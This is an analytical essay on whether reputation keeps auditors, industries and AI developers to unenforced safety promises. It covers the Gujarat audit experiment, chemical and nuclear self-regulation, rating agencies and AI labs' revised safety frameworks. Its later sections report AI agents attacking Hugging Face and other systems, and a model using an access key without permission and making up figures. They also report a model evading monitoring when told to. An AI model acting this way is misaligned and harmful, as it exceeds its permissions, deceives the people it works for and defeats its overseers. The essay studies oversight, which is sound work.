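Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

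- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so an auditor lost no income by reporting bad news.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements, often called back-checks, so a false reading might come to light.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

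Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing acceptable numbers rather than measuring carelessly.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, so pollution fell much less than false reporting did. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

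This is better evidence about overseers than any laboratory game, because the auditors were professionals doing their ordinary work for ordinary fees. Auditors filed mostly false reports under one set of incentives and mostly honest ones under another, which suggests that their characters were not the main problem. Under the old system, auditors won business by being known for leniency. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone.

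The regulator could order a plant to close, and the plants it was most likely to punish cleaned up the most. So the experiment doesn't show that honest reports are enough without penalties, either.

AI companies could copy some of the arrangement without new laws, for example by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors at random. Back-checks would be harder than they are for chimneys, where a second technician can put a probe in the same place and compare the two readings. Two competent teams might test an AI model for dangerous behaviour in different ways and honestly disagree. To catch an auditor who had cut corners, the second team would need the same access to the model and an agreed list of tests.

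### From students to companies

The workers in Santa Barbara gave up $4 to keep their word. In Gan's model of a race between AI labs, a month's delay costs a lab about $16 billion in expected winnings. Under the guilt formula, the same γ is enough even if the temptation and the harm to others both grow a billionfold. But nobody can feel a billion times as guilty, so a conscience strong enough to protect $10 may do little to protect a large part of the public.

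In the laboratory, one person made the choice and knew that one other person would bear the result. In a company, a decision that lets the public down is also divided among several people. One manager shortens the schedule, another decides which tests to drop, and a third writes the public statement from a summary, so each can feel that someone else made the decision. They also have obligations to investors and colleagues, who are much closer to them than the public is and may rely on them just as heavily.

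Pettit himself doubted that his mechanism would work at a distance. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), he concluded that people who meet only online lack good grounds for trusting each other, whether they rely on the other being trustworthy or on the other wanting their esteem. A developer and its users are in some ways better placed, since the company has a name and its leaders are famous. But hardly any user knows who decided how long to test a model, so that person has little esteem to lose.

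Even among workers who had promised in writing, about a fifth shirked. If each of the accord's six signatories independently had the same 79% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would do so would be about one in four. This figure is only illustrative, because companies differ from students and watch what their rivals do. But a single defector in a race can put pressure on everyone else, so a motive that works on most people may not be enough.

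The laboratory evidence applies better to individuals inside companies than to the companies themselves. A head of testing who publicly signs a statement that the tests took place, and will have to answer questions about it, is in much the same position as the worker who wrote a promise to the employer. That person might refuse to sign a false statement even if nobody could disprove it. Whether the company would then delay the model or find somebody else to sign depends on financial incentives that the experiments did not include.

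## What happened in other industries that relied on reputation

Companies in other industries have also promised to behave well. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies promised to run cleaner and safer plants, with no penalty for those that didn't. Operators of nuclear power plants set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Credit rating agencies, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, argued that they had to be honest because their business depended on their good name.

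### A reputation that companies share

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies suffered too. Insurers became wary of anything involving chemicals, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

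Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe a shared reputation as a kind of commons, like a fishery that any one boat can spoil for the rest. To measure it, they tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical businesses for five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period.

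A shared reputation weakens each company's incentive to be careful, but it also gives careful companies a reason to make careless ones improve. Companies usually respond by adopting a joint code of conduct, which can protect the industry's reputation either by preventing accidents or by persuading the public to worry less about the ones that happen.

### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check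 it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether this was enough. Federal figures on each large plant's toxic emissions, collected since 1987, made the test possible. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies took part in Responsible Care, and they owned about a third of the plants.

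King and Lenox compared the plants as follows:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year.
3. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.
4. They compared how quickly the scores of members and non-members improved.

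Responsible Care's members improved more slowly than non-members. They were also dirtier to begin with, which suggests that some companies joined for protection from criticism. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The evidence therefore suggests that the program failed to speed up its members' progress, but not that it slowed them down.

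Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. The code may also have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept to their old pace. If the code caused this, comparing the two groups would make it look like a failure.

Emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Michael Lenox credited this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Reputation may therefore have affected how chemical companies behaved, but it had the help of a law that made plants report their emissions.

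Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counts accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that some companies already had to cut certain air pollutants by law, which made joining cheaper for them but should not have affected accidents directly. They estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by 69%.

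That figure is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and implies that without the code members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. If it is roughly right, companies kept the part of their promise that was in their own interest. Accidents raise a company's insurance and legal costs, and managers can prevent many of them by paying more attention. Cutting pollution, by contrast, requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

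The code did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that once Responsible Care began, an accident at one company had a negligible effect on the share prices of the others. Accidents at member companies accounted for the improvement. These companies had opened their plants to visitors, advertised heavily and coordinated their emergency response. Barnett and King found no sign that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, though comparing periods cannot rule out the effects of every other change around 1990.

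If an industry learns to reassure people after an accident, its members lose less business when their shortcuts are exposed. The loss may then be too small to deter shortcuts, which could weaken a trust-based equilibrium.

In response to critics, the industry required its members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, though serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Both results are still disappointing compared with those of the reformed audits in Gujarat.

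### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations and promise to keep checking themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which industrial plants kept such promises under the Clean Air Act.

Plants were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Threats beforehand therefore seem to make promises less sincere, while inspections afterwards seem to help companies keep them. This fits the laboratory evidence that some people want to keep their word, but it also suggests that companies need reminding.

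Plants with poor records, which most needed to change, were less likely to follow through on their promises. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, had found a similar pattern in releases of toxic pollution. Accidental and other abnormal releases fell at plants that had promised to police themselves, but the study found evidence of this only at plants with clean records.

Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' better motives but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their study supports the first claim better than the second. Every plant they studied was subject to the Clean Air Act, so the study cannot show how well companies would keep their promises without a law behind them. Regulators also choose which plants to inspect, and the plants they watch closely may differ from the others in other ways.

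### Nuclear power: companies that could not afford each other's accidents

The most encouraging case is American nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the improvement in safety that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

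The book's title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman, who said that each licensed company was "a hostage of each other licensee". After the accident, investors had sold shares in electric utilities generally, and Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since. The companies also shared a mutual insurer, so damage at one plant could cost the owners of the others money.

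A shared reputation had not been enough to make chemical companies cut pollution faster, but nuclear power differed in several ways. INPO had far fewer members, so a careless one could not go unnoticed. It sent teams of experts to inspect plants instead of relying on companies to assess themselves. Chief executives learned how their plants compared with others, and a bad result embarrassed them in front of peers whose businesses they were endangering.

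Caution was also less risky for these companies because government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not have to fear losing customers to a rival. AI developers don't have this protection when they delay a model.

Finally, a regulator backed INPO. Rees calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the Commission its assessment of a company, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. This was rare, but every company knew that ignoring INPO could lead to it. The arrangement resembles the nested model of the Japanese villages, where a fairly easy duty upholds a much harder one. For INPO, the easy duty was reporting a dangerous plant.

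Rees's book is a history of one industry, and it cannot isolate INPO's effect. Every American nuclear operator joined, which left no non-members for comparison. The National Academies record that the Commission was considering stricter regulation while the industry was organising itself. Companies would also have learned from Three Mile Island even without INPO. Better safety after 1979 could therefore have come from peer pressure, fear of the regulator or experience.

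Observers also disagree about how tough the Commission was on the industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the campaign group POGO, accuses the Commission of giving in to the industry and quotes a senior official who complained of this in 1987. If POGO is right, INPO may have achieved its results with less government pressure than Rees supposed, or the results may have been less impressive. On the other hand, La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, found that staff at a nuclear plant had made the regulator's demands part of their own pursuit of quality. Enforcement did not seem to weaken their wish to do the job well.

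Peer pressure also had limits. In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten through most of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin layer of steel. Lochbaum (2017) says that if the lid had burst, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. He reports that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and their hurry to restart the reactor. This happened more than 20 years after the industry founded INPO, at a company that had good reason to know how damaging an accident would be.

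### Rating agencies: when one kind of customer becomes too valuable

Credit rating agencies resemble the outside auditors in the White House accord. They judge other companies' products for the public's benefit, and the companies they judge usually pay them. The agencies defended this arrangement by arguing that a rating is worth paying for only if investors believe it, so an agency that sold favourable ratings would soon lose its customers.

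In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found in a formal model that reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, such as securities that bundle thousands of mortgages.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agency could earn up to 100 a year, of which m comes from complex securities and the rest from ordinary bonds. Half the complex securities deserve the top rating, and their issuers pay only if they get it. An honest agency therefore gives up m/2 a year. A dishonest one collects the full 100, but has a 5% chance each year that investors find out and it loses all its business. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty pays if:

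m/2 ≤ 0.45 × (100 − m/2)

The left side is what the agency gains from a year of inflated ratings, and the right side is the future income from honest ratings that it can expect to lose.

| Possible income from complex securities | Gain from inflating for a year | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40.5 | Yes |
| 50 | 25 | 33.75 | Yes |
| 80 | 40 | 27 | No |

The rating agency stops being honest once complex securities make up more than about 62% of its possible income. As that share grows, the agency has more to gain from inflating ratings and less honest income to lose.

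The threshold also depends on economic conditions. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation varies with fees, the risk of default and competition for skilled analysts. In a boom, few borrowers default, so a bad rating can go unnoticed for years. If the yearly chance of exposure in the example falls from 5% to 2%, the agency becomes dishonest once complex securities make up about 31% of its possible income.

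Mathis and colleagues also found that an agency that relies heavily on complex products is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. This is probably because issuers will pay most for a rating that investors trust. The public could therefore trust an overseer most when it is least reliable.

The rating agencies' record fits the model. Mathis and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the three main agencies gave AAA, the top rating, to a growing share of securities backed by subprime mortgages over the eight years studied. Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, and the failure of these securities helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. *The Credit Ratings Game*, by Xavier Freixas and his co-authors, opens with an April 2007 message in which an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows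 and we would rate it".

But the growing share of AAA ratings does not prove that the agencies were dishonest. They had little experience of how such loans would perform in a housing crash, and honest analysts who trusted optimistic forecasts could have made the same mistakes. Reputation can fail under the model's assumptions, but the data show only that ratings changed in the direction the model predicts.

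*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) disputes the usual explanation that credit ratings lost their value because issuers pay for them. It blames regulators' reliance on ratings instead. In its model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay. But a bank or pension fund that is required to hold highly rated bonds needs the ratings whether or not it trusts them, so an agency can lose investors' trust and keep its customers. This may help explain why the three main agencies survived the financial crisis and still dominate the industry.

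Cole and Cooley's explanation suggests that if a law or a large customer required AI developers to have an audit but did not check its quality, auditors would have a guaranteed market and less to lose by being lenient. Mathis and colleagues propose that issuers pay a central platform, which would choose the rating agency, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants.

### What separated success from failure

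Andrew King worked on both of the chemical industry studies of reputation and pollution. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he later said that effective programmes share pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. The histories of the three industries support most of this and add other conditions. They are too few and too different to show which condition matters most, but AI developers today more fully meet the conditions that help companies organise than those that helped nuclear operators keep their word.

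1. **There are few companies, and they can watch each other.** The AI industry meets this condition. Six companies signed the White House accord, whereas Responsible Care had about 160 members in 1996.
2. **One company's accident harms the others.** AI developers partly meet this condition. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the leaders of five other companies also ended up making promises at the White House. Customers may react differently from politicians, since they can leave a disgraced developer for a rival.
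3. **Being careful costs little, or pays for itself.** This was true of many measures to prevent chemical accidents, and limited competition made caution affordable for nuclear operators. It may be true of AI failures that annoy paying customers. It is not true of long safety tests that delay a model during a race.
4. **Inspectors examine actual conduct against demanding standards.** The accord promises outside assessment of each company's controls, which is more than Responsible Care originally offered. But the companies will meet to set the standards themselves.
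5. **Inspectors can afford to give bad news.** The accord does not secure this. An auditor that specialises in the most advanced AI models has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one could cost it much of its income. A large firm with plenty of other work would be in a stronger position, as the model of rating agencies implies.
6. **The findings reach somebody who can act on them.** Chemical plants had to report their emissions, and INPO could go to a regulator with the power to shut a reactor. The accord requires no public reporting and gives no authority such a power.

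## Have AI developers kept promises that nobody could enforce?

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and for most of that time no law required them to keep any. Their record is harder to check than the chemical industry's because nobody collects official figures on how carefully companies test their models. Most of the evidence comes from what developers publish about themselves, leaks, and accidents too large to hide.

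### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised to look for flaws in their models by attacking them before release (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what their models could do. The last two promises were to study AI's risks to society and to use AI against problems such as climate change. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

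In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23, while Apple met only four. The results varied even more between promises than between companies.

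| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information on risks with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the agreed list | 2 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

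The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but the company scores they report fit only the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, though they may still have protected their models, because a company may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping attackers. The companies had promised public reports on only some of the subjects scored, so a company can score low because it neglected a subject or because it didn't disclose what it had done.

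Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images still got full marks for labelling them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Making a promise easy for outsiders to check was apparently not enough to make companies keep it. Visibility seems to have worked best where the company also gained from being seen. Reports on what a model can do fit the idea that visibility is enough, but they also advertise the product. Rewards for reporting flaws are a better test, because they must be publicized to attract reports and they invite strangers to find fault with the product. The average score for that promise was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

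The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. They include the best-known names in AI, so fear for their reputations may have played a part. But the promises were also better suited to them than to companies that mostly use other people's models. The study also can't show what any of the 16 would have done without promising.

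### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies went further. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish, before a summit in France in early 2025, a safety framework naming the levels of risk it would consider "intolerable". Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists those available in early 2025. Eleven companies had one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though xAI's was only a draft. Signatories without one included Inflection and the Chinese company 01.AI. Some late signatories had little time to write one, since the British government was still adding companies to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,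 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. Each company chooses its own limits, runs its own tests and decides what the results mean. Outsiders can at least see whether a company leaves its limits in place as its models approach them.

### What happens if rivals do not follow

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and even "critical" ones if a rival had already released something similar. The change was smaller than these labels suggest, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without safeguards.

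The clause about rivals is also narrower than Fortune's summary. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company considers what it would do if another developer released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if:

- it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
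- it publicly acknowledged the change;
- it kept its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shared information to support that claim.

If every developer adopted this clause, none could use it to undercut another, because each would have to stay more careful than the rival it was responding to. But one careless developer without such a rule could lead all the others to become almost as careless. The first condition might prevent that, but OpenAI would judge whether it had.

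OpenAI kept one strict rule. If a model reached the level of ability it calls Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

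In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required at the level below, High. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI answered that they applied only when high cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model had not shown the second ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

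Both sides can cite the framework. Its description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with", and the list of required safeguards beside that description makes no such exception. But another table in the framework links a report on these safeguards to working alone for long periods. When the wording is this loose, a developer can decide what it promised after learning how hard the promise would be to keep.

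Anthropic's change went further. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 and quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

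The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a fuller explanation. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

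Gan's model of a race between three labs gives this argument some support, since one lab's restraint brought only 27% of the safety that a common rule would, though that is still a benefit. But any developer can make the same argument about all the others, and if companies cannot see inside each other's labs, a promise that depends on confidence in rivals' conduct may never take effect.

### Is revising a promise the same as breaking it?

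Developers say a safety policy has to change as they learn. Anthropic writes that it always meant its policy to be a "living document", and it has published nine versions in less than three years. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the framework's Critical level. Neither company hid its changes, and customers who relied on the old promises could read the new ones.

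Some revisions clearly reflect experience. Anthropic now admits that it can't say in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so it asks for a strong overall argument that the model is safe. It must also now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and at least one disinterested outside expert must review the report once the models can do most of the company's research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the earlier versions with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with giving lawmakers an idea they put into state law. But he complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, and that it will now release a model whenever its own arguments satisfy it.

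Dropping the pause pledge is harder to defend as a lesson learned. Anthropic said it did so because of what rivals might do, but it also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before anyone had tested it. Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board compared keeping such a rule to being tied to a mast. Ulysses had his sailors tie him there because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause is useful for the same reason, because it commits a company before it is tempted to continue. It loses most of that use if the company can withdraw it when the temptation approaches.

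Openly withdrawing a promise is still better than quietly breaking it. When a company announces that it will no longer pause alone, the public knows what to expect, and people who dislike the change can respond, though trust can restrain developers only if someone does.

### What the safety indices measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, tries to create that pressure by grading companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material and the companies' survey answers.

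| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade for information sharing | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D− | F |

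Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four fell, one rose and three stayed the same. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near certain limits. Pausing was the part of the companies' Seoul promises that would have required a sacrifice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

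All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers how well they have prepared to keep control of much more powerful AI. This may be partly because publishing costs less. But nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, so a company might get a poor grade however much it spent. The grades are also expert opinions about policies and documents. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, they do not certify how safely a particular model behaves.

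Disclosure has not improved steadily. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates developers on 100 indicators, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added less open companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

### When OpenAI reached its own limit

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw and acted without human direction. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said that this looked Critical to them. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack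 might not qualify. OpenAI promised a review but did not tell Nolan whether the models met its definition.

OpenAI then slowed down. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and new automated monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

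In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first suspecting that the model was Critical.

OpenAI had therefore delayed its most important product during a race, at considerable cost, without being ordered to by any authority. The purely financial models would predict this only if OpenAI thought it had a lot of trust to lose. But the pause was partial, since smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also wrote the new safety standards and then decided it had met them. Whether it kept its promise to halt depends on when it had "specified" those safeguards, which outsiders can't establish.

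OpenAI's motives are just as hard to separate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fifteen states had demanded that it preserve evidence about the attack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. By then OpenAI also had to follow some safety-framework rules in California and the European Union, so its conduct in 2026 is weaker evidence about trust alone than its conduct in 2023.

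OpenAI has since limited who can use its most dangerous functions. It first offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to customers it had vetted. It also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Restricting a release costs less than stopping one, since vetted customers still pay and everybody else can buy the ordinary version. A company that wants to avoid blame for a wave of hacking would probably do this even if it cared little about the public.

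### Reporting its own failures

OpenAI admitted in its published account of the Hugging Face attack that some early warning signs "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, Astra, was harder to monitor than the previous one and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try.

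The company was less open about some other incidents. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software library RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

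On 16 September OpenAI promised to report such behaviour regularly and published six cases. In one, a model used somebody else's access key without permission to look up county earnings figures, failed to find them and made some up. In another, a model that needed a source for its answer put a file on the internet and cited it. None of the six had serious consequences. OpenAI had discovered at least three of them on 25 May, 16 weeks before it published them, according to dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

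The new reports go beyond what European rules require. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious breaches and serious harm, but those reports go to the authorities, not the public. OpenAI says it will publish cases even if they harmed nobody, and sometimes before it has fixed the problem, which gives its critics material they could not have found on their own. A wish to be trusted could explain this conduct.

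OpenAI's reporting is a limited check on shirking because its own senior safety staff decide which cases to investigate. The company says that the six reports are not a full account of the cases it knows about and do not show how often its models misbehave. The reports would raise the chance that people learn of a shortcut only if they included failures that OpenAI would rather keep quiet and that nobody else has noticed. Customers also have to compare developers fairly. If they leave a company that reports its failures for one that doesn't, they discourage both companies from reporting.

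Openness does not make a model safe either. OpenAI had the highest score of the 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study, yet its agents later attacked Hugging Face. One case cannot show that disclosure is useless, and companies with the most capable models have the most opportunity for this kind of accident. But someone reading OpenAI's reports in 2024 could not have predicted from its score whether its test environments would contain its agents two years later.

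### What insiders say

Employees of AI companies can see shortcuts that customers can't. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They would have had little reason to ask if they thought concern for reputation was already slowing the industry enough, though some may have trusted their own employer and worried about its rivals.

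Employees can also punish a developer by leaving. By August OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, OpenAI was restrained partly by the need to keep its own staff's trust. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and they may learn of a skipped test the same day. But this restraint weakens as people leave, because those who care most about safety are likely to go first, and those who remain may object less.

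Some employees have resigned with public warnings. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* also reported that Evan Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended. The two men seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether Anthropic is handling it responsibly.

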